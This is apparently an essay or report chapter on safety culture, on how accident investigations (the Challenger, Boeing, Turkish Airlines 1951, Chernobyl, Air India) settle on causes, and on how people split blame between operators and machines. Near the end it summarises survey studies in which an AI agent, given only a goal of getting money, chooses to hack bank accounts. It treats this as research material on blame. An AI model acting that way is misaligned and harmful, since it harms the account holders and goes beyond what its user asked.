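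Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had expected no gas to reach the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it damaged one. Engineers at NASA and at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, studied the damage, calculated that the ring could lose more material and still seal, and accepted the risk. When damage appeared again, they took the previous safe flight as evidence that it was tolerable. Over several years, they came to expect damage that would have stopped the programme at the start.

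The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules, though many people concluded that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. The schedule mattered because it had long shaped what counted as a good reason to delay, so the engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Information was also split up, and the officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

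The data were stronger than the discussion that night suggested. By the count of the presidential commission that investigated, rings had suffered heat damage on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the other 20. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is:

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 300. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the results exaggerates the effect, but the pattern still deserved attention. The managers missed it because they compared only the flights with damage and left out the undamaged ones, nearly all of which had flown in warmer weather.

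Vaughan's account is more persuasive about the years of drift than about the last night. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause a catastrophe. So the damage had not become normal to everyone, and managers overruled people who still found it alarming. The idea of normalization also fits the Therac-25's operators better than AECL, which denied that overdoses were happening rather than coming to accept them as tolerable. At Boeing, uneven access to information probably mattered most, since employees who knew about the ten-second simulator test apparently never told the FAA.

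### Measuring safety culture

Investigators often describe such failings as a poor safety culture, as the NTSB did with Uber. The term "safety culture" spread after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. In 1991 an international advisory group on nuclear safety defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance".

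Organisations usually measure safety culture with a questionnaire. Employees rate on a five-point scale how far they agree with statements about their managers, their colleagues and the reporting of problems. Some surveys instead place the organisation on one of five levels, from "pathological" to "generative". In a generative organisation, people look for problems and share what they find.

Meta-analyses of such surveys find a modest link with accidents. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis put the correlation at about 0.2, which means that survey scores account for 4% of the variation in accidents. Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) found a correlation of about 0.4, or 16% of the variation, for the shared view of a work group, but below 0.2 for the views of individuals. Part of the link probably exists because people give their employer lower scores after seeing a colleague hurt. Jeremy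 Beus and colleagues reported in 2010 that injuries predicted the scores better than the scores predicted injuries.

These studies mostly count everyday workplace injuries, which are common enough to analyse. A company can be good at preventing falls and cuts and still ignore a flaw in its product, so their correlations are weak evidence about disasters.

In *Assessing Safety Culture*, Antonsen compares a safety culture survey of workers on the Norwegian oil and gas platform Snorre Alpha with two investigations of a later blowout there. The survey, completed in 2003, had favourable results. In 2004 the operating company, Statoil, lost control of a well, and gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite. The investigations described a very different organisation from the one described in the survey. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame the loss of control on a culture of improving business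 performance. They also point out that the 35 or so people who stayed aboard broke several safety regulations while bringing the well under control, which is a problem for any survey that treats following rules as a sign of a good culture.

Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, repeated the comparison with a Dutch military helicopter squadron. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 pilots and crew members completed a ladder survey, which placed the squadron near the top of the ladder for openness. A few weeks later, in 2013, one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. The pilot and co-pilot had both seen the post, but the co-pilot had decided not to mention it. The researchers concluded that if the survey had any predictive value, it predicted the opposite of what it found.

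That conclusion goes too far, because one accident cannot show that good scores predict accidents. Showing that would require data from many squadrons, including some with poor scores and some without accidents. A survey also covers ordinary days, while accident investigators look for what went wrong on a bad one, so their findings will almost always be more negative. And one of the squadron's survey answers was a good warning. When asked what happens after a safety report, 39% chose the description in which nothing changes, more than chose any other. The investigators later found that a similar collision had happened three years earlier and that the organisation had not learned from it.

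A fairer reading of both cases is that a favourable average is a poor guide to the risk of a serious accident, and that specific complaints deserve more attention than the overall score. Interviews can help find those complaints. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reports that questionnaires and interviews gave different results at Norway's rail administration, and argues that questionnaires alone are insufficient. The National Academies are more hopeful about assessments. They believe assessments could reveal problems before accidents do, and recommend that companies carry them out regularly.

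### Explanation or new name

The nuclear definition of safety culture can lead to circular reasoning. If a good culture is whatever ensures that safety problems get the attention they deserve, then any accident that follows an ignored problem proves that the culture was bad. Saying that AECL ignored the reports because it had a poor safety culture would then mean little more than that it ignored them because it tended to ignore reports.

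Blaming an accident on safety culture explains something only if there is evidence about the culture apart from the accident. The best evidence is a record of how the organisation handled other warnings, ideally made before anyone knew the outcome. AECL responded in much the same way to several hospitals and to the Canadian regulator, which suggests a shared habit rather than one engineer's misjudgment. The details are still the useful part of the explanation. A company can create a procedure for following up reports, but staff who are told only to improve the culture have to guess what to do.

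### The expert panel on Boeing

A panel of experts began a year-long review of Boeing's safety culture in March 2023, under the reform law passed after the 737 MAX crashes. It read over 4,000 pages of company documents, studied seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety. It had asked for proof that Boeing put safety above all other priorities, but did not find objective evidence that matched the company's description.

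The most useful findings concern how Boeing handled warnings. Boeing had an online system called Speak Up for reporting concerns, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Those reports did not consistently reach the company's safety system, and employees who reported concerns did not always learn the outcome. A manager who set an employee's pay could also investigate that employee's report, and some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. These specific faults could stop a warning about a design flaw, and Boeing can correct them without agreeing on a definition of culture.

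The panel also looked at executives' incentives, including their annual bonus for 2022, of which product safety made up about 4%. That share is low for a company that described safety as its top priority, though executives also stand to lose much more than a bonus if the company's aircraft crash.

The review is limited as evidence because the panel did not publish how many interviewees held each view. It also examined no other manufacturer, so readers cannot tell whether Boeing was unusual. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees beforehand, which may have made them guarded. The report came out seven weeks after the door-panel accident of January 2024, so it did not predict the accident, and the panel's members wrote that recent quality problems had increased their concern.

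The FAA announced in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 recommendations. Most of the evidence of change since then comes from Boeing. Boeing (2025) reported that it had doubled a network of employees who promote its safety system to more than 1,000. This figure only counts participants, and the panel had already noted that Boeing measured its safety training by how many people completed it, not by what they could do. A survey Boeing sent to more than 900 employees in 2025 is more relevant. It found a statistically significant improvement since 2022 in how employees perceived interference with delegated work, but 38% did not respond, and Boeing does not give the size of the improvement. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that 79% of staff were proud to work there. Pride does not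 measure safety, however, and the same employees wanted leaders to listen more and be more visible.

In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing take over the final safety checks on all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the two had reached similar findings while taking turns doing the checks. This is better evidence than a survey because it compares Boeing's judgment with the FAA's. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, and the checks concern whether a finished aircraft is fit to fly, not whether its design is sound.

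Boeing has paid the $3.1 million penalty that the FAA proposed in 2025 (Ryan, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, 2026). In November 2026, the Department of Transportation's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

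## How accident investigations settle on a cause

Many people have usually had a chance to prevent an accident caused by an automated system, and official investigators decide which of their failures to call a cause. Most countries investigate civil aviation accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flying. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, but published findings still tend to read as if they assign blame.

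### From evidence to final wording

Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. Investigators first collect the flight recorders, wreckage, radar data and witness accounts. They then test parts, run simulations, reconstruct the sequence of events and write a draft report. The other countries normally have 60 days to comment. The lead country must either amend the report or, if the commenting country wishes, attach the comments.

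Keeping blame out of this process helps because people speak more freely to an investigator who isn't trying to punish them. But the way causes are worded can still imply blame. Under Annex 13, an omission can be a cause of an accident, and identifying a cause does not imply fault. However, thousands of people fail to prevent any given accident. An investigator who writes that an aircraft crashed because its crew failed to monitor the speed has chosen the crew because monitoring was their job, and has therefore already judged that they did it badly.

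US accident boards rank causes by separating the probable cause from contributing factors, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash. Michael Holloway of NASA and Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow counted the causes given in selected US aviation accident reports from 1996 to 2003. Investigators had attributed more accidents to human error than to any other single factor. They also cited management or regulation in many reports, but more often as contributing factors than as the main cause.

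A count of what investigators write can't show that they are wrong, since people at the controls may in fact cause most accidents. But there are reasons to expect investigators to tend to blame the operator even when the evidence doesn't support it.

### Why findings lean towards the operator

The operator's last actions are the best-documented part of most accidents. After a Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam in 2009, for example, investigators published a transcript of the last 11 minutes of cockpit audio. Nobody keeps a comparable record of design meetings. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), Boeing had decided in 2004 not to warn pilots about the fault involved and could not explain why when investigators asked.

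Every cause has earlier causes, so investigators have to stop tracing them at some point. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that people stop when they can't trace the causes any further, when they reach something familiar that seems to explain the accident, or when they find something they know how to fix. A pilot's mistake often meets the last two conditions, because pilot error is a familiar explanation and an airline can respond by ordering more training.

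Another factor is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four endings had been. People who were not told the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Groups told of other endings also gave higher probabilities to the ending they had heard, although at least three of the four groups had been told a false one. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

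Fischhoff's participants were reading about an unfamiliar war, but experts are vulnerable to a similar effect. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in real cases where a patient had been harmed. Some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with everything else unchanged. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was described as permanent.

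Hindsight should make everyone's decisions look worse, including the designer's. Boeing's decision in 2004, for example, seems more careless to a reader who knows about the crash. The bias affects operators more, mainly because investigators examine many more of their decisions, often second by second.

Finally, investigators depend on manufacturers. After the crash near Amsterdam, they examined the altimeter at its maker's sites in France, the flight control computer at Honeywell and the autothrottle at GE, and they visited Boeing in Seattle twice. As in certification, this dependence is hard to avoid, but it gives manufacturers influence over the technical findings that pilots killed in the crash cannot have. The Dutch investigators sent their draft to 16 parties, including the pilots' spouses, but the spouses were unlikely to match Boeing's engineers on technical points.

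### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

A Boeing 737-800 with 135 people aboard was approaching Schiphol airport on the morning of 25 February 2009. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. At about 2,000 feet, the left one gave a height of −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter, so it switched to a mode meant for the last 27 feet before touchdown and cut the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked, so it kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path as the aircraft slowed.

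For 70 seconds the aircraft's behavior looked normal, because air traffic control had brought it in too high and the crew wanted to slow down and descend. But the speed fell below the 144 knots they had selected and kept falling. A third pilot was in the cockpit because the first officer was new to the 737, but all three were occupied with the landing checklist, according to *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010). At 460 feet the control columns shook to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back. The captain applied full power nine seconds after the warning, too late to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

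Boeing knew that this could happen. In 2004 its safety review board had discussed two flights on which a false altimeter reading put the autothrottle into landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, the review board concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in. By the manufacturer's figures, there were seven reports of the autothrottle cutting power in this way between 1999 and 2008, in about 44 million flight hours:

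7 ÷ 44,000,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

That is rare, but it is about 160 times the limit for a failure that would be catastrophic without the crew. Boeing's conclusion therefore depended on pilots intervening, as its analysis of MCAS later did. The true rate was probably higher, because pilots seldom reported altimeter faults. Turkish Airlines' recorders showed such faults on 148 of 1,143 flights, and crews had not logged most of them. The aircraft that crashed had cut its own power in the same way on two other flights in the previous two days, and neither crew reported it.

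The Dutch Safety Board commissioned a study of the crew's behaviour from Sidney Dekker, a professor of human factors who had flown the 737 part-time. His *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) and the Board's final report give the same sequence of events but differ in emphasis.

| Issue | Dekker | Dutch Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Why the crew missed the loss of speed | The automation did what they expected, then carried on for too long with little sign of it | Nobody was monitoring speed and nose angle closely, and the high approach masked the fault |
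| Continuing the approach | No persuasive evidence of a rushed approach; continuing looked reasonable to the crew | The crew should have abandoned it at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land |
| What the crew knew about the altimeter | They had reason to think that using the right-hand autopilot protected them from the fault | They could not have known that the autothrottle was using the false reading |
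| Remedy | Telling pilots to watch harder still lets one faulty sensor mislead the autothrottle | More reliable altimeters, a better autothrottle, more stall training and possibly a spoken or sounded low-speed warning |

The Board's formal conclusion names the faulty altimeter, the crew's failure to monitor speed and nose angle, and their incorrect response to the stall warning. It leaves out the decision to let the autothrottle rely on one altimeter, and Boeing's 2004 decision that this was safe. Elsewhere in the report, the Board criticised Boeing, writing that Boeing, not the airline, had the main responsibility for solving the altimeter problem and could reasonably have realised that the effect on the autothrottle might be dangerous. Newspapers drew different lessons from the report. HeraldNet's *Boeing altimeter blamed in Turkish 737 crash* mentioned only the equipment in its headline,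 while DutchNews' *Faulty altimeter, crew failings caused Turkish airline crash* (2010) named both the equipment and the crew.

### Did the Americans soften the report?

In January 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Chris Hamby of The New York Times reported that the Board had removed or played down criticism of Boeing after a US team from the NTSB, the FAA and Boeing objected. In the article, which the NZ Herald republished, he pointed out that a single faulty sensor had triggered a powerful automatic command in all three accidents. Dekker's study had gone unpublished for more than ten years, and Dekker estimated that the final report contained about one page of it. The Board published the study the day after the article appeared.

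Much of the evidence was already public, because the Board had printed the comments on its draft in an appendix. From 2006, Boeing had equipped new aircraft with software that compared the two altimeters, but the software did not work on some older aircraft, including the one that crashed. In its draft, the Board called it "remarkable" that the owners of those older aircraft had no such option. The Americans replied that nobody had identified an unacceptable risk, GE called the sentence potentially "unfairly accusatory", and the Board deleted the sentence. At the Americans' request, the Board also added criticism of the crew, including a remark that the captain could have used the situation to teach the first officer a lesson about following procedure.

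Boeing told The New York Times that manufacturers' work with the authorities was "typical and critical to successful investigations". It also said that the 2009 and MAX accidents involved fundamentally different inputs and phases of flight. Joe Sedor, who led the US team, said it was not unusual for investigators to change a draft after comments, or for US officials to submit their comments jointly with Boeing. He accepted that reliance on one sensor had contributed to the 2009 and MAX accidents, but warned against reducing them to that one factor. A spokeswoman for the Board said that the Board alone had decided not to publish Dekker's study, and that it had used the parts it considered relevant.

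The appendix supports part of the accusation. The Americans plainly changed the report's emphasis, but so did others defending their own part in the accident. Thales, which made the altimeter's computer, argued that −8 feet was within the valid range and therefore not an error by its product. Dutch air traffic control argued that the captain was ultimately responsible for a safe flight. The Board also rejected some American comments, including a claim that the aircraft was descending too fast at 1,000 feet. It dropped a finding that the altimeter system did not meet all US certification requirements, but British investigators had questioned that finding as well as the Americans. The published comments do not show that anyone outside the Board asked it to withhold Dekker's study, so NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020) slightly overstates the evidence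 when it reports that the American comments led to the study's omission.

The crew still deserved serious criticism. Airspeed is one of the first things a pilot learns to watch, and the remedy was to switch off the autothrottle and add power. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) noted that every other crew known to have faced similar altimeter problems had coped. That counts against these pilots, though their high approach hid the fault, and most of the other crews probably did not have that problem. Dekker has the better argument about prevention, because a system that normally works will sometimes fail while its crew is busy, and software that compares two altimeters protects every crew, including inattentive ones. After the crash, Boeing adapted this software for the older aircraft, and the FAA required airlines to install it.

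David Woods, an Ohio State University professor who had supervised Dekker's doctorate, believes a franker report should have dissuaded Boeing from relying on one sensor again in the MAX. This is possible but hard to establish. The published report already explained that the autothrottle had acted on false readings from one altimeter and that Boeing had counted on pilots to intervene, so the engineers who designed MCAS could have learned the lesson from it.

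### Chernobyl in 1986 and 1992

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, reviewed the Chernobyl accident twice, so its two reports are a better test of how much a finding depends on who supplies the facts. The first report, published in September 1986, five months after the explosion, relied on what Soviet experts had presented at a meeting in Vienna.

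On the night of 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. The reactor's power had dropped almost to nothing during the preparations. To raise it, the operators withdrew most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. They ran the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 or more. At 1:23 a.m. they pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

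INSAG's 1986 report attributed the Chernobyl accident mainly to a remarkable series of operator errors and violations of operating rules, and said that features of the reactor had made their effects worse. The report also discussed the reactor's design. In this type of reactor, water absorbs neutrons, so the reaction speeds up when the water boils away. At low power, this effect was strong enough to make the reactor unstable.

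INSAG revised its account in 1992, after two groups of Soviet experts reported information in 1991 that was new to it. The most important new facts concerned the control rods, each of which had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. With nearly all the rods withdrawn, pressing the shutdown button could therefore cause a surge. INSAG now thought such a surge might have been what finally destroyed the reactor. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed the effect in 1983. The designers had told other plants that they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did so.

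Several of the supposed violations also turned out to be within the rules, which did not prohibit sustained operation below 700 megawatts or running all eight main pumps, and allowed the staff to disable an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. The operators had still committed one serious violation by leaving the equivalent of about eight rods in the core, when the minimum was 15. But the designers had not made clear to them that this margin was essential for a safe shutdown, and the control room had no convenient display of it.

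The 1992 report gave most weight to the reactor's physical characteristics, the design of its rods, and the fact that the operators had brought the reactor into a state that no procedure covered and no independent body had studied. It still called their critical actions "most ill judged". Hindsight was probably a minor influence on the first report, since INSAG knew the outcome equally well when it wrote the second. The first report was wrong mainly because of its source. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, was a deputy director of the institute that had supervised the reactor's scientific design. INSAG had no independent access to the people or documents that could have corrected the account, and two of the operators at the controls had died of radiation sickness within weeks.

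### The opposite complaint about Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Investigators can also say too little about the crew. Ethiopia's final report on the second MAX crash, published in December 2022, gave the most probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but complained that the report neglected the performance of the crew and the airline. It argued that the pilots could have recovered by correctly using the procedures available at the time. It wanted the cause to include the airline's failure to prepare them for the fault, since Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions four months before the crash. The NTSB also thought that a bird or another object had probably broken the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian report attributed the sensor's failure to electrical faults that dated from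 the aircraft's production.

France's investigation bureau, the BEA, made a similar complaint and pointed to the period before MCAS first activated. The crew had not followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed and had left the engines at take-off power. The aircraft later exceeded its maximum speed, and at high speed the forces on the tail make trimming by hand very hard. The BEA considered the crew's actions and poor coordination to have played a part in the accident. Both agencies said Ethiopia had not attached their comments, although Annex 13 requires this, and the NTSB found only a link to an outdated version of its comments.

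All the parties to this dispute had interests to protect. The NTSB represented the country that had designed and certified the aircraft, and the Ethiopian state owned both the investigation bureau and the airline. The BEA's support makes the complaint more credible because France had less at stake, although a French company makes half of the MAX's engine. A fuller report would have examined the high engine power, for example, because other airlines could train for it. But the complaint does little to clear MCAS of blame. The pilots were dealing with a shaking control column and conflicting instruments from takeoff, and Boeing had certified the aircraft on the assumption that they would cope.

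Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors in chronological order and did not rank them. They included Boeing's assumptions, the single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part and the crew's coordination. Without a ranking, the report is harder to summarise in a headline, but the airline and the manufacturer can each find their own part without arguing about whose was the main one. However, readers learn little about which factor mattered most.

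### Air India flight 171

The investigation of an Air India crash shows how hard it is to avoid assigning blame before the cause is known. On 12 June 2025 a Boeing 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. Both engines had lost power after their fuel switches moved to "cutoff". A year later, *One year of Air India tragedy* (The Week, 2026) reported that human error and a technical fault both remained possible. The preliminary report paraphrased an exchange in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. It did not identify the speakers.

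By July 2026 investigators had found no defect in the mechanism that locks the fuel switches, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). That makes accidental movement less likely but does not establish who or what moved them. The captain's father has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation. On 18 November 2026, with the final report still unpublished, the government told the court that the official investigation was in its final stage and asked for an adjournment of two to three weeks, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). Outsiders may struggle to check the report's account of the cockpit because investigators say Indian law forbids them to release the recordings, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026).

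## How people divide blame between operators and machines

Official investigators can take a year or more to name a cause. By then, reporters, prosecutors and the public have often decided whom to blame, and Elish argues that they tend to blame the operator. Psychologists have tested similar ideas by describing accidents to volunteers and asking who was at fault. Their results support Elish in some situations and contradict her in others.

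### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the system's reputation, and it can happen without anyone intending it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash so that the people inside take less of the force.

Besides Three Mile Island, Elish's main case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. When its airspeed probes froze, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. The design then made the mistake harder to recognise. The pilots' control sticks did not move together, so neither could feel what the other was doing. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the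 nose, which was the right response, set the warning off again. All 228 people aboard died. The French investigators listed system feedback and training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

Elish traces the blame placed on pilots to a mismatch between control and responsibility. An autopilot controls the aircraft for most of a flight, but a decades-old US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for its operation. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if the handover goes badly. In that case, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

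Elish argues that people blame operators more than others who had at least as much control, and that this blame is misplaced. Either claim could be true without the other. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later charged only Vasquez. The first claim fits that case well, but the second fits it poorly, because Vasquez had a fair chance to prevent the crash. The second claim is harder to assess for the Air France pilots. Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover, and lowering the nose is the basic response to a stall, but few pilots would find it easy to trust that response when it sets off an alarm.

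A few well-known accidents can't show how often operators become crumple zones. Elish gives the Therac-25 as a case where they did not. In June 1986 a New York Times headline attributed a death to a "Computer Mistake". Part of Elish's explanation is that crumple zones form soon after a highly publicised accident, whereas the Therac-25 overdoses became public only after people had investigated their causes. By the time of that headline, the physicist in Tyler had already reproduced the software fault.

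### Shared control

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested how people assign blame when a person and a machine both make a mistake. They told 786 Americans about a car with a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. Each driver could be a person or a machine. The main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the backup did nothing, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each caused the death. The table shows the average of the two ratings.

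| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants' blame ratings for a machine were 11 to 15 points lower when its partner was a person than when its partner was another machine, although the machine did exactly the same thing. Their ratings for human drivers barely changed. The image of a crumple zone is therefore slightly misleading here, because the blame did not shift from the machine to the person.

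The machine had no such advantage when it alone was at fault. In another version, the main driver was on a safe course but the backup swerved into a pedestrian. A human backup scored 87 and a machine backup 84. Awad and colleagues also asked 973 people about dilemmas in which the car would kill either one pedestrian or five, and found no difference between human and machine drivers.

Many real systems hand control to a person shortly before an accident. Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, gave 30 potential jurors sixteen short accident reports in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. The accident followed within moments in some reports and after half an hour or more in others. The weather, the traffic and the driver's recent practice also varied. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely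 the AI). The average was 12.5, and every report averaged below 28. When Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers, a new group of 30 also averaged 12.5. A third group averaged 15.4 when the alternative was the company that made the AI. Avery calls this tendency to blame whoever receives control "fumble bias".

Those averages probably overstate the bias. A driver who has been in control for half an hour may well deserve most of the blame, and the car experiments don't show how people would judge a driver who took over from another person. Avery compared human and machine partners in a second experiment, with 130 people and a different scenario. A judge followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a Black defendant, when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the charges were later dropped. On a scale where 0 put all the fault on the judge and 50 was an even split, the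 average was 38 if the recommendation came from an AI and 47 if it came from a human expert. This nine-point gap better measures the effect of having a machine as a partner, and it is much smaller than the skew toward blaming the drivers.

### When the machine acts alone

People can also blame machines more than humans. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, ran two studies, with 198 and 317 people, in which a single driver made a mistake and crashed. Each participant read about either human or automated drivers, and participants blamed the automated drivers more for the same mistakes. The difficulty of the situation affected blame far more. In the larger study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones.

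Participants thought the automated drivers were more likely than human drivers to make a mistake. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even when they doubt that machines can meet it.

Awad and colleagues made a similar comparison in a study of 779 people and found no difference. A lone human driver and a fully automated car each scored 76 for failing to avoid a pedestrian. Two features of the studies may help explain why the results differ. The accident in Awad's study was simple, and the larger of Franklin's studies found no conclusive gap between human and automated drivers in simple situations. Franklin's participants also rated only the driver, so anyone who wanted to blame the car's manufacturer could only blame the car, which may have raised its score.

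Users of AI agents may set a goal without saying how to reach it, which raises a further question about blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people in Britain and the United States judge an AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts. Each participant read one of three versions of the scenario and rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

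| What happened | Blame on user | Blame on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided to seek money and chose to hack | 49 | 73 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the crime. A user who gives an agent an innocent goal is therefore not an obvious "crumple zone" (a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure), although a blame score of 50 is still high for someone who only asked for money.

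When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, people still judged a human more severely than an AI for the same act. A person who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders scored 87, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a person's orders. A person who chose to hack after an AI had only asked for money scored 94, compared with 74 for an AI in the same position.

Research on robots also suggests that people blame a machine more when it appears to act independently. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) summarises an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot described as autonomous almost as much as they blamed its human partner. When the robot was not described as autonomous, they blamed it about as much as they blamed the surroundings.

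### Adding the developer, removing the AI

The answers also depend on which parties the questionnaire includes. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, which had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Blame on the user fell, especially in the version where the user had only asked for money, while judgements of the AI hardly changed. When nobody mentions the developer, people may therefore put some of the developer's share of the blame on the user.

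Mentioning the developer does not seem to be enough to shift blame away from the driver. Avery's participants could blame the developers or the company, but they still blamed the driver. The important difference may be that Carro and Lagnado told people what the developer had done wrong. If so, operators have a strong interest in investigations that examine design decisions, because people are unlikely to blame a company for a decision they have never heard of.

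In a US court, an AI cannot be at fault because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects mock jurors. Each of 199 Americans judged two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the reading checks, 69 assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

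One participant's answers show how the division of blame can change. The third column shows the shares that would have resulted if the participant had divided the AI's 15% among the others in proportion to their existing shares.

| Party | First answer | In proportion | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 47% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| AI | 15% | – | – |

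The company ended up with less fault than when the AI shared it. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive about $13,000 less under the second answer than under the proportional one.

Nguyen and colleagues give two figures for how often blame "leaked" from the AI to the victim or the user. The higher one is 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, but it assumes that the company should take over all of the AI's share, so a participant who scaled up the other three shares proportionally would count as leaking blame. The figure is 27% when measured against proportional shares, which is better evidence of a real shift away from the company. Most mock jurors did not make that shift, and most had not blamed the AI at all.

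Blame is also different from payment. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lima and colleagues, whose respondents held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. A juror could therefore blame an operator and still want the company to compensate the victim. In Avery's study, however, 35 people placed legal liability on the driver as heavily as blame, though Avery asked who should be liable, not how much each party should pay.

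### Why operators attract blame

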